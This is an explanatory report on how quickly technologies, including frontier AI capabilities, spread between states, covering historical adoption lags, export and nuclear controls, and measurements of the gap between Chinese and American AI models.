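# How fast frontier AI capabilities spread between states, and what sets the speed

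## What it means for a capability to spread between states

The diffusion of technology between states is the spread of a capability, such as gunpowder weapons, steam power or the atomic bomb, from the state that had it first to others. The term also covers the later spread within a state, from the first users to everyone else. Diffusion has taken anywhere from months to centuries. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a recent case. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity* that a small number of firms in the United States and China produce the most capable systems. Every other state depends on those two countries to some degree.

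Measuring such a delay means deciding what counts as having the technology. A government may know that a machine works, own one, be able to build one, or have thousands in daily use by people who understand them. Years can separate these four stages. For a long time most of the world navigated with the American GPS signal, though hardly anyone outside the United States could have supplied a replacement. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski attribute the rival systems to the risk of being denied access. China developed BeiDou, Russia restored its older GLONASS network, and the Europeans, though American allies, paid for Galileo. Together the three programmes cost tens of billions of dollars. Satellite navigation therefore has at least two arrival dates in Europe, because Europeans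 were using it long before they could provide it themselves.

### What an AI model is, and why a copy costs so little

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called model weights, together with a program for combining them. Each weight sets the strength of one connection in a network of simple processing units. During training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. The final weights contain everything the training achieved, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model. A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given date, so a model can leave the frontier as better ones appear, even if its weights stay the same.

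Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run AI models. It requires specialised chips, buildings to house them and electricity to power them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the first stage of training, which uses the most compute, occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips for weeks or months. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, including data and skilled labour.

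A trained model is a file, so it can be copied without repeating the training. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. If each took one byte of storage, the model would fit on a single large hard drive, and a second copy would cost as much as another drive. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights from theft, points out that a competitor who obtained a model's weights could serve the model to customers at negligible marginal cost.

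That last claim is too strong, because running a model also takes compute, and the newer "reasoning" systems, which work through intermediate steps before answering, take much more. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers an extreme case in which the compute for training stops growing while the compute for running a model rises a hundredfold. A thief running the stolen model on the scale of today's leading services would then pay far more to run it than the owner had paid to train it. The assumption about training is doubtful, since Woodward and Rogoyski put the growth in the cost of the leading edge at two to three and a half times a year. But even without that assumption, a thief who copies a model for almost nothing must still pay to run it.

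### One AI system and four ways of having it

Suppose a company in state A trains a system that plans military supply. It works out which parts, fuel and crews each base will need next month and revises the plan when a bridge closes. State B wants it too.

B's officials first learn that the system works, perhaps from a public demonstration. B can then spend money on the problem with less fear that no solution exists, but knowing that the system works doesn't show B's engineers how to build one. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of the American developer OpenAI, which in 2019 published details of the architecture, data and algorithms behind its language model GPT-2. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it published almost no such details, although every user could see what the model did.

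B might next rent the system. Its planners send requests over the internet to the company's computers, while the weights stay in A, so B can use the system only for as long as A permits. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the developer Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the order covered foreigners living in the United States and even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers, though its older models stayed available. Foreign users got Fable 5 back on 1 July, with tighter safeguards. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude from this that a producing state can withdraw a rented model at any time, without notice and usually without any contractual remedy for the customer.

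A download is much harder to undo. If the company in A publishes the weights, making the model open-weight, B can store the file and run the model on its own machines. Neither the company nor A's government can recall the file. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes several levels of access between total secrecy and full publication, including paid access that lets customers partly retrain a model without possessing it. Theft is another way to get the file, though the same report identified no publicly confirmed case as of December 2025.

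Even with the file on its own machines, B may not be able to make the next model. Developers of open-weight models usually withhold the training data and training code. If A's company later trains a better planner and sells it only at home, B is left with the old version and whatever improvements its own engineers can add. To make an equivalent system, B needs compute, data and people who have done such work before. Distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, offers a partial shortcut. B could collect the plans that A's system produces and train its own model to imitate them. This takes few resources, but it requires a more capable model to imitate, so by itself it cannot take B past the leader.

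Analysts differ over when a state counts as having a capability. Pilz and colleagues first assume that an actor has only the capabilities of systems it can train itself, then relax that assumption to include rented access, published weights and theft. Woodward and Rogoyski ask which forms of control a small or middle-sized state could realistically achieve, and conclude that it could run models on its own terms but not train them at the leaders' pace. A state that looks far behind under the first approach may look quite well supplied under the second.

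Finally, B's armed forces have to use the planner. Someone must put the stock records of every base into a form the system can read. Officers need training, and commanders must settle who is responsible when a plan fails and how far a quartermaster may overrule the planner. B gets none of this by downloading the planner. The four events also do not have to happen in a fixed order. B could run its whole supply service on a rented planner it cannot build, while a third state could train an excellent one and never use it outside the laboratory.

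### Capability gap, calendar lag and catch-up time

Someone who says one state is a year behind another could mean any of three quantities. The capability gap is the difference in measured ability between leader and follower on the same date. The calendar lag is the time since the leader first had the ability that the follower has now. The catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's level if the leader stopped advancing. Gan (2026) distinguishes the three in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a study of how rival powers might agree to pause AI development. A small invented example shows why.

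Suppose the leader scores 30 points on a test at the start of year 1, 50 at the start of year 2 and 90 at the start of year 3. The follower reaches 30 at the start of year 2 and 50 at the start of year 3. During year 2 it also buys many chips, which would let it advance much faster on its own.

| | Start of year 2 | Start of year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's score | 50 | 90 |
| Follower's score | 30 | 50 |
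| Capability gap | 20 points | 40 points |
| Calendar lag | 12 months | 12 months |
| Follower's speed if the leader stopped | 10 points a year | 40 points a year |
| Catch-up time | 24 months | 12 months |

Over the year, the gap has doubled, the lag has not changed and the catch-up time has halved. Observers could therefore use correctly calculated figures to reach three different conclusions: the follower is falling behind if they measure the gap, keeping pace if they measure the lag, and closing in if they measure the catch-up time.

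The lag and the catch-up time can differ because the lag depends on how fast the leader progressed in the past, while the catch-up time depends on how fast the follower could make the same progress from now on. In Gan's illustrative model, whose inputs are assumptions about a scenario and not measurements, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has halted, because the follower has less to learn from the leader as the gap closes. With the leader's compute, the same follower needs 4.4 months.

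Test scores are also a proxy for what a model can do in practice. Pilz and colleagues separate performance, which they treat as a hard number, from capabilities, meaning the problems a model can solve in the real world. Performance tends to rise smoothly, but a capability may appear suddenly. Suppose a supply planner is useless below 45 points. The follower in the example then has nothing it can use at the start of year 2 and a working planner at the start of year 3, even though the capability gap has grown in the meantime. None of the three measures, applied to models, shows whether an army has reorganised its depots.

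### Invention and adoption

Invention is making something new for the first time, and adoption is its use by people who did not invent it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a project with Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan adds a step between the two called innovation, which turns an invented method into a product. He calls the product's spread through society diffusion. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, gives an example: a developer creates a new language model, another firm builds a legal research tool on it, and large numbers of law firms are persuaded to buy the tool.

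An arrangement that is good for invention may be poor for adoption. Ten rival states might together produce five useful inventions in a decade, but each could take thirty years to reach all ten because every government guards its workshops. One large state might produce a single invention in the same decade and have it in every province within five years. Counting inventions would favour the rivals, even though the large state brings its invention into general use much sooner. The reverse could also happen, with frightened neighbours copying one another within months and a single ruler forbidding the new device everywhere at once. Only evidence on adoption can settle which case is more common, and a list of famous inventions doesn't provide it.

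Rivalry has both slowed and sped up the spread of capabilities. Pilz and colleagues write that leading AI developers became reluctant to publish their methods partly to protect their competitive advantage and partly because of the danger of misuse. Competition can therefore slow the spread of knowledge from the same research it funds. With satellite navigation, distrust helped spread the ability to build the technology. Galileo was not the first such system, but it gave Europe a capability for which it had previously relied on others.

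### Three things that "scale" can mean

People who argue that large scale speeds up or slows down technology often confuse three properties of a region. Political fragmentation is the division of a connected region among several independent states. The size of a state is the number of people, and usually the amount of money, under one government. The connected population is the number of people among whom goods, travellers and ideas move fairly freely, whoever governs them.

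Suppose a region of 100 million people under one government splits into ten states of 10 million, and people in those states still trade, travel and read each other's books across the new borders. Fragmentation rises and the typical state is a tenth of its former size, but the connected population is still 100 million. If the ten governments then close their borders, the connected population of each state drops to 10 million, though the number and size of the states stay the same. A large state can have a similar effect at home by forbidding movement between its provinces.

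Real countries differ just as much. Luxembourg has fewer than a million inhabitants, but its firms hire, buy and sell across the European Union, which has roughly 450 million people. North Korea has around 26 million people, but its government lets very few of them travel or read foreign publications.

Wealth, population and the number of independent governments could each affect speed in a different way. A large treasury helps with a big single expense, such as training a frontier model. A large connected population makes someone who needs an idea more likely to meet someone who has it. Having many independent governments means more chances for one of them to try something, but also more decisions before all of them have it. For AI, these properties can suggest different speeds for the same country. A small state with good internet connections can download an open-weight model about as easily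 as a state of a billion people can, but it has far fewer taxpayers to cover the cost of training one.

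## How long earlier technologies took to reach other states

Economists have made the broadest measurements of adoption. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found an average adoption lag of 45 years, with shorter lags for newer technologies. The technologies were steam and motor ships, passenger rail, freight rail, the telegraph, the telephone, electricity, cars, trucks, passenger aviation, air freight, oxygen steelmaking, mobile phones, personal computers, MRI scanners and the internet.

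### Inferring an arrival date from a growth curve

Governments rarely recorded when the first telephone arrived, but they were much more likely to record how many telephones they had, or the tonnage of their steamships. In a working paper with the same title as the published one, Comin and Hobijn (2008) explain how they use such totals to estimate when a technology arrived. The mean lag in that version was 47 years, so its figures for single technologies may differ slightly from the published ones.

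In their model, a technology is a stream of successive versions, and a country gains from having a wider range of them. The second version adds far more than the fifty-first, so use grows quickly just after adoption and then settles towards a steady trend. If one country's steamship tonnage is still climbing steeply when another's has levelled off, and differences in income don't explain it, the country with the steeper growth probably adopted steamships later.

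Written out, with m as the logarithm of the total in year t, the equation is:

m = β₁ + y + β₂t + β₃[(μ − 1) ln(t − T) − (1 − α)(y − l)] + ε

Here y is the logarithm of national income and y − l the logarithm of income per head. β₁ sets the overall level, β₂ the steady trend, and ε is the error. Comin and Hobijn fix two constants in advance. They set μ, which governs how much variety helps, at 1.3, and α, capital's share in production, at 0.3. T, the year of adoption, appears only inside the logarithm. The slope of ln(t − T) is 1/(t − T), which is 0.2 a year five years after adoption, 0.05 after twenty years and 0.01 after a century. Comin and Hobijn use this bend in the curve to estimate T. They estimate β₂ and β₃ from American data, which they trust most, then keep those values and find the β₁ and T that best fit each other country. The lag is T minus the year of invention.

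The estimates for steam and motor ships count from 1788, when an inventor took out the first American patent on a steamboat. The estimated adoption years are 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. The Japanese date is the starting year that best fits the later growth of the merchant fleet, assuming that the Japanese curve bends like the American one. It can't be the year the first steamship arrived, because the shogun's navy was already sailing steamships in the 1850s. The fit is poor because the Second World War destroyed nearly the whole fleet. An adoption lag estimated this way seems closer to the time before a technology took off commercially than to the time before anyone in the country had it.

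The average lag was 118 years for steam and motor ships, 101 for passenger railways, 56 for the telegraph, 46 for cars, 34 for passenger aviation, 14 for personal computers and 8 for the internet. The lag was about 4.3 years shorter for each decade later that a technology was invented. Differences between technologies account for 54% of the variation in lags, and differences between countries account for 18%.

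The latest lags are short partly because of how the data were selected. The records stop in 2003, and Comin and Hobijn used only countries with more than ten annual figures for a technology. For the internet, which they date to 1983, a country needed figures from about 1993, so one that got the internet in 2000 was excluded. The longest estimated lags are about 11 years for the internet and 20 for mobile phones, which date from 1973. These are almost exactly the longest lags the rule allows. Older technologies had much longer to arrive before the records stopped, and their lags shortened too. Comin and Hobijn find nearly the same trend before 1950 as after it, so the acceleration is probably real, although its most recent part is hard to measure.

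Their method also gave no usable date for about a third of the 1,278 country-technology pairs with enough data. In most of these failures, the curve placed adoption more than ten years before the invention, often because a country's records began after the fastest growth had ended. Old technologies in poor countries were especially likely to drop out. Comin and Hobijn suspect that this makes the average lag of poor countries look too short.

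### Lags converged while intensity of use diverged

In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) extended the method to 25 technologies in 139 countries and found a similar average lag, 42 years. They also estimated how intensively countries used each technology. On a graph of use against time, a longer lag shifts a country's curve to the right, while lower intensity shifts it down permanently.

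They compared 17 rich countries, which they call Western although the group includes Japan, with all other countries. Their fitted trend lines imply roughly these values for technologies invented in three different years.

| Year of invention | Lag in Western countries | Lag elsewhere | Difference | Intensity elsewhere, as a share of the Western level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 37 years | 79 years | 42 years | 55% |
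| 1920 | 17 years | 27 years | 10 years | 33% |
| 1970 | 12 years | 16 years | 4 years | 26% |

Individual technologies vary widely around these trend lines, particularly for intensity, where the year of invention explains only 11% of the variation outside the West. But the two trends run in opposite directions, and both held in every alternative specification Comin and Mestieri tried. By the late twentieth century, a poor country could expect to get a new technology only a few years after a rich one, but to use far less of it.

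Average income in the Western group was 1.9 times that of the other countries in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. Comin and Mestieri calculate that changes in lags and intensity together account for about three-quarters of the widening. Lags mattered more in the nineteenth century, and low intensity mattered more in the twentieth.

An earlier paper by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that countries' levels of use of a typical technology converged by about 4% a year. This is compatible with Comin and Mestieri's result because the earlier paper followed each technology as it aged, whereas Comin and Mestieri compared older inventions with newer ones. Poor countries can slowly catch up in telephones and still start further behind in computers. Comin and colleagues also found that countries keep much the same ranking from one technology to the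 next, so the late adopters tend to be the same states each time.

Mobile networks may be an exception to the divergence. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo expanded the data to 31 technologies and found that developing economies had reached 98% of rich countries' intensity for third-generation mobile networks and 135% for fourth-generation networks. But they measured intensity by the number of people living within reach of a signal, including people with no phone, so these figures are weak evidence about use.

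The same update gives reason to doubt that every new technology spreads quickly. The lag averaged 56 years for solar power, counted from the silicon cell of 1954, and 37 years for electric cars. The figure for electric cars depends on counting from a General Motors prototype of 1973, although electric cars were already on the roads in the 1890s. Counting from the 1890s would add about eighty years to the lag.

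### Dates for six military technologies

An average over 139 countries is a poor guide to how soon a rival great power will catch up, since the rival is likely to be the second or third state to get the technology. Military cases are more useful, provided the dates refer to comparable events. In the table below, "prototype" covers a test, an early trial in war or a first ship. "Purchase" means the state got the equipment from abroad, and "force" means it had enough equipment and trained people to affect a war.

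| Capability | First possession | Second state | Later adopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunpowder weapons | China, powder about 800, oldest dated gun about 1288 (prototypes) | England, 1327, first recorded use in Europe (prototype) | France, 1430s–1440s (force); Ottoman Empire, 1453 (force, with hired gun-founders) |
| All-big-gun battleship | Britain, 1906 (prototype) | Germany, 1909 (prototype), 1914 (force) | United States, 1910 (prototype); Brazil, 1910 (purchase); Japan, 1912 (prototype) |
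| Aircraft carrier | Britain, 1918 (prototype) | United States, March 1922 (prototype) | Japan, December 1922 (prototype), 1941 (force); France, 1927 (prototype); India, 1961 (purchase); China, 2012 (rebuilt from a purchased hull) |
| Fission weapon | United States, July 1945 (prototype) | Soviet Union, August 1949 (prototype) | Britain, 1952; France, 1960; China, 1964; India, 1974; Pakistan, 1998; North Korea, 2006 (all prototypes) |
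| Fusion weapon | United States, November 1952 (prototype) | Soviet Union, November 1955 (prototype) | Britain, 1957; China, 1967; France, 1968 (all prototypes) |
| Armed drone | United States, February 2001 (prototype), October 2001 (first combat use) | Britain, 2008 (purchase); Israel probably earlier | Pakistan and Iraq, 2015; Nigeria and Turkey, 2016 (first combat use; Iraq and Nigeria by purchase) |

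The delay in the gunpowder row could be forty years or six centuries, depending on which events are compared. Chinese inventors made gunpowder around 800, according to AHA's *The Great Divergence in Global Military History* (2015). The English friar Roger Bacon wrote down a formula sometime between 1248 and 1267. Peifer, in *Transfer of Military and Naval Technology 1325–1650*, thinks Europeans learned it from Mongol or Arab intermediaries, so England was certainly not the second power in the world to have gunpowder, only the first in Europe with a recorded use. Europe had the recipe about 450 years after the Chinese invention, but its first gunpowder weapons came only about forty years after the oldest dated gun.

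Those weapons achieved little for a century. Early cannon were no better than the trebuchets, large stone-throwing engines, that armies already had. Peifer explains the change by cheaper powder, longer barrels and a technique from the 1420s for forming powder into grains, which made it stronger and slower to spoil. By the 1430s and 1440s, armies could take in weeks towns that once would have held out for months. Craftsmen carried the skill from place to place and sold it to whoever paid, and Mehmed II hired German and Hungarian founders for the guns that breached Constantinople. (European guns later surpassed Asian ones, an outcome that some historians attribute to rivalry among European states.)

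HMS Dreadnought entered service in December 1906, and the German navy had a comparable ship less than three years later, in October 1909. Designing and building a battleship takes roughly that long, so German engineers had little left to discover. The US Congress authorised two all-big-gun ships in March 1905, before Britain had laid Dreadnought's keel, so the United States was not really copying. Brazil could not build such a ship but had one by 1910, from a British yard. The Ottoman government also ordered from British yards but got no battleships, because Britain seized both in August 1914.

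States took much longer to build a carrier force than to acquire their first aircraft carrier. Japan commissioned its first carrier four years after Britain did, and sent six to attack Pearl Harbor nineteen years later. China bought an unfinished Soviet hull from Ukraine in 1998 and took fourteen years to put it into service. Most navies have never operated a carrier, largely because of the money and organisation required.

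The nuclear dates are for tests, which can come years before a usable weapon. Britain exploded a device in October 1952 and delivered bombs to its air force in November 1953, but had no bombers able to drop them until 1955. The fusion device the United States tested in 1952 needed refrigeration and was far too heavy for any aircraft, while the Soviet Union dropped its own from a bomber three years later. France tested a fission bomb more than four years before China did, but China tested a fusion bomb before France, only 32 months after its own fission test.

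Even the first date for drones is open to dispute. The US Navy flew torpedo-carrying drone helicopters in the 1960s but gave them up, and an American drone fired a guided missile in a 1971 test that did not lead to an operational force. The table starts with the Predator because it stayed in use. Israel's military censor barred reports of the country's armed drones until 2022, although outside accounts describe strikes from the mid-2000s. Britain was for years the only foreign buyer of armed American drones. Iraq and Nigeria bought theirs from China, so American reluctance to sell changed who supplied them and perhaps delayed them by a few years.

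### Britain's bans on exporting machines and artisans

In 1718 Parliament made it an offence to recruit British artisans for work abroad. A 1750 law banned the export of tools for making wool and silk textiles, a 1774 law did the same for cotton and linen, and later acts extended the list. Parliament lifted the restrictions on artisans in 1824 and those on machinery in 1843, after some years of licensing machinery exports.

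Richard Arkwright patented the water frame, a water-powered machine for spinning cotton, in 1769. By 1784 Johann Gottfried Brügelmann was running a mill with Arkwright's machinery near Düsseldorf. Samuel Slater, who had been apprenticed to Arkwright's partner, sailed for America in 1789 without any drawings. He rebuilt the machines from memory and had them working in Rhode Island by the end of 1790.

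The laws must have delayed the water frame by less than the full wait of about fifteen years in Germany and twenty-one in the United States, because foreigners would have needed some years to build mills and train spinners under any law. The bans also failed to stop rival suppliers from growing. William Cockerill, a mechanic from Lancashire, was building wool-spinning machines in what is now Belgium by 1799, and his family's firm went on to sell machinery across the continent.

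The bans may have slowed wide use more than first arrival, since a mill owner abroad had to pay a smuggler's price or accept a local copy. But the bans can't account for the long lags elsewhere. Comin and Mestieri date mechanised spinning to 1779 and find an average lag of 130 years across 23 countries. Britain repealed the machinery ban 64 years after that date, so for a country with the average lag, more than half of the wait came after anyone could legally buy a British machine.

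### Controls on nuclear technology

The United States at first tried to keep its knowledge of the atomic bomb secret. An act of August 1946 cut off even Britain, whose scientists had worked on the wartime bomb. Britain took six more years to produce its own bomb, while the Soviet Union, the main reason for the secrecy, took three. The first Soviet bomb was a close copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki, built with the help of spies inside the American project. The law may have delayed Britain longer than the Soviet Union, though the Soviet Union also spent far more.

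Bomb design soon stopped being much of an obstacle. Between 1964 and 1967 an American weapons laboratory asked a few newly qualified physicists to design a bomb from public sources, and concluded that their design would probably have worked. The hard part was producing enriched uranium or plutonium, and controls came to focus on that. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects civilian plants. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. After India's test of 1974, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, exporting states agreed on common limits on nuclear sales.

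Pakistan's nuclear program gives a rough idea of how long denying a technology can delay a state. In 1978, under American pressure, France withdrew from an agreement to build Pakistan a plant for extracting plutonium. Pakistan's own plutonium-producing reactor didn't start up until 1998. But the engineer A. Q. Khan had brought designs for uranium centrifuges home from the Netherlands, and most analysts think Pakistan could have assembled a uranium bomb by the late 1980s. The French withdrawal therefore delayed the plutonium route by two decades, but probably delayed Pakistan's ability to build a bomb by no more than ten years.

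Elsewhere the delay has lasted half a century and continues. American pressure ended weapons work in South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s, and again in Taiwan in 1988, and neither has a bomb today. But both relied on the United States for their defence, so Washington could threaten much more than a refusal to sell equipment. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but the number is now thought to be nine. The controls don't explain the whole difference, because some states that could have built a bomb decided against it. Sweden, which had the reactors and the engineers, dropped its plans in the 1960s.

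The nuclear controls still did better than the British bans, partly for physical reasons. One man could memorise the design of a spinning frame and take it across the Atlantic, but enriching uranium takes large plants and specialised parts from a few suppliers, which inspectors and intelligence agencies have some chance of finding.

### Which technologies get counted

Comin and Mestieri chose their 25 technologies from a collection of 104, keeping those with good coverage of both rich and poor countries and records of early growth. They assume that these 25 represent all major inventions of the period, but nobody can check that assumption with the same data. They would have excluded a technology that ten states tried and dropped.

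The United States, West Germany and Japan each built one nuclear-powered merchant ship and then gave up on the idea. Germany launched an aircraft carrier in 1938 but never completed it. Abandoned projects like these leave fewer statistics behind, and historians have less reason to look for them. Peifer describes a school of historians who want to study dead ends as closely as successes, and he thinks the approach has considerable merit.

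Leaving out states that never adopted a technology has a similar effect. The seven states that tested a fission weapon after the United States did so an average of 27 years later. That average excludes more than 180 countries that have never tested one, some of which tried to build a bomb and failed. Because it covers only states that succeeded, it is the wrong number for predicting how soon a particular rival will have a weapon.

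Famous military technologies probably also spread faster than ordinary ones, because many governments wanted them badly enough to pay, spy or recruit foreigners. Secrecy, however, can make spread look slower than it was. Israel is missing from the list of tests because it has never acknowledged the nuclear weapons that most observers believe it has had since the late 1960s. Including it at about 22 years would lower the average slightly.

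## How far behind the leader other states are in AI

So far, AI has spread between the leading states much faster than most earlier technologies did. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that American developers had made every frontier model since 2023, and that Chinese models had trailed the American ones by an average of seven months up to December 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. Estimates of the lag for 2026 range from about two to nine months. Much of the difference arises because analysts disagree about which models to compare and when to count two models as equally capable.

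### A lag that grows daily and falls in steps

Epoch measures the gap with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model available and counts back to the last date when the best American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. The longest gap, 14 months, ran from the release of GPT-4, in March 2023, to that of the first Chinese model to surpass it, in May 2024.

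The lag grows by a day every day between Chinese releases, then drops at once when a strong Chinese model comes out. Applying the same rule to Epoch AI's scores of September 2026 gives a lag of seven months on 15 July 2026, when Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max was the best Chinese model. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 the next day, and the lag dropped to 4.4 months.

Epoch also recalculates its scores as new results come in, and a change of one point can move a lag by months. In Epoch's December 2025 data, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145.1 and OpenAI's o3 scored 146.8, too far apart to count as equal. By September 2026, the scores were 146.1 and 147.1, close enough to count as equal. This shortened the estimated lag on 6 November 2025, when Kimi K2 Thinking came out, from nearly seven months to about five.

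### Why eight points can mean four months or seven

Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed, so the gap between open and closed models is roughly the gap between China and the United States. Epoch AI found that from 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average 8 points behind the best closed one on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with a lag of four months. But the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate an 8-point gain takes almost seven months.

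Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, was the best open-weight model of that spring. In the September scores, it had 151.0 points, while the leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, had 158.6.

| Method | Lag of Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Divide the gap of 7.6 points by 14 points a year | 6.5 months |
| Count from the first American model with a higher score (Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025) | 5.0 months |
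| Count from the first American model that was clearly better (probably GPT-5.2 Pro, 11 December 2025) | 4.3 months |

The first two figures differ because American scores rose in jumps. The record went from 150.3 points to 153.1 when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, so Kimi K2.6, at 151.0, counts as level with the frontier until the day before that release. This takes about 1.8 months off the lag. But by 20 April the American record had not moved for six weeks, which added 1.5 months to the lag and nothing to the gap. The remaining difference of about 1.2 months arises because the frontier rose faster than 14 points a year that winter. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April, the gap rose from 7.6 points to 10.7, while the lag grew by three days.

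The last row uses the matching rule behind Epoch's four-month average. Epoch randomly resamples its benchmark results many times and recalculates every score each time. It counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the samples. The error ranges of Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3 Pro overlap enough that Kimi K2.6 would probably pass. When Epoch instead required the open model's central score to be higher, its average lag rose from four months to six. The matching rule therefore accounts for about two of the three missing months, and jumps and uneven speed account for the rest.

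The six-month figure is the better measure of the calendar lag. The 5% rule also makes it easier for a model to count as level when Epoch knows less about it. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, a closed model from September 2025, has an error range from 140.5 to 157.8, which is so wide that the model could plausibly match any American model of its day.

An earlier Epoch estimate put the open-weight lag at three months for January 2023 to October 2025, less than half the Chinese lag over almost the same years. This is partly because the best open-weight models of 2023 and much of 2024 came from Meta, an American company, so the open-weight lag did not yet measure China's. Epoch also gives two reasons why its open-weight figures may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public tests, and closed laboratories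 do not always release their best models.

### CAISI's estimate of eight months

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, found a longer lag. Its May 2026 evaluation found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model released in April, was about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026).

CAISI used a form of item response theory, a technique that exam boards use to compare students who did not all answer the same questions. It treats each AI model as a student and each benchmark task as a question. Model *i* has an ability θᵢ, task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is:

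pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of solving the task is one half. CAISI knows only which tasks each model solved, so it estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit those results, which covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks. A model gets a high ability estimate by solving tasks that most others fail. CAISI then fits one trend line to the best American models and another to the best Chinese ones, and measures the lag as the time between the two lines.

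On CAISI's scale, each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. If V4 has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should have a 93% chance. The gap between the two models' overall benchmark scores is smaller than this because benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks.

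| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 99% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 97% |
| FrontierScience | Research-style science problems | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing faults in software | 81% | 74% |
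| ARC-AGI-2 (not public) | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench (not public) | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |

V4 was within seven points of GPT-5.5 on six of the nine benchmarks and more than thirty points behind on the other three. Because its results are so uneven, a single ability score describes V4 poorly, and the overall lag depends heavily on how much those three benchmarks count. CAISI weights five subject areas equally but uses only one benchmark each for hacking and abstract reasoning, so those two benchmarks carry about two-fifths of the weight. CAISI also had to estimate V4's hacking score from a subset of the challenges.

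DeepSeek's own tests give a very different result, putting V4 about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then roughly two months old. Against any charge that it picked unfavourable tests, CAISI says it committed to its test suite before it saw the results. This rules out choosing tests by their outcome, but CAISI still had to decide which subjects to include and how to weigh them. Keeping tests private prevents developers from training models on the questions, but it also prevents outsiders from checking them, and CAISI built PortBench itself.

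CAISI belongs to a government department with a stake in the result. When it published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025, its parent agency, NIST, quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". A second measurement from another organization is therefore useful, and Epoch provides one. It scores V4 Pro at 149.2 points. The first American model to score higher was GPT-5, at 150, in August 2025. CAISI also identified GPT-5 as V4's equal. The strict lag is eight and a half months, or six and a half with Epoch's one-point allowance.

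The agreement covers only one model. By Epoch's scores, V4 Pro was not the best Chinese model when it came out. Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, scored slightly higher and had a lag of five months. CAISI said only that V4 was the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated.

Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covered another Chinese open-weight model. GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June and had about the same overall ability as GPT-5.2, which dates from the previous December, so the lag was roughly six months. That is two months shorter than in April, but changes in the testing could account for some or all of the difference. The results for GLM-5.2 leave out abstract puzzles, one of V4's worst subjects, and add a second hacking benchmark. CAISI also ran the mathematics tests with instructions that Z.ai supplied, and the scores were 5–10% lower without them.

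### Hacking

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's counterpart to CAISI, estimated in July 2026 that two Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fall at the short end of that range, since on cyber tasks the model matched Opus 4.6, which was just over four months old.

The joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 better than GLM-5.2 and well below the best American models, but did not convert the difference into months. In one test, models had to turn known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The best American models managed the most serious kind of attack, running code of their own choosing on the target, in 20 of 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 managed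 it in none.

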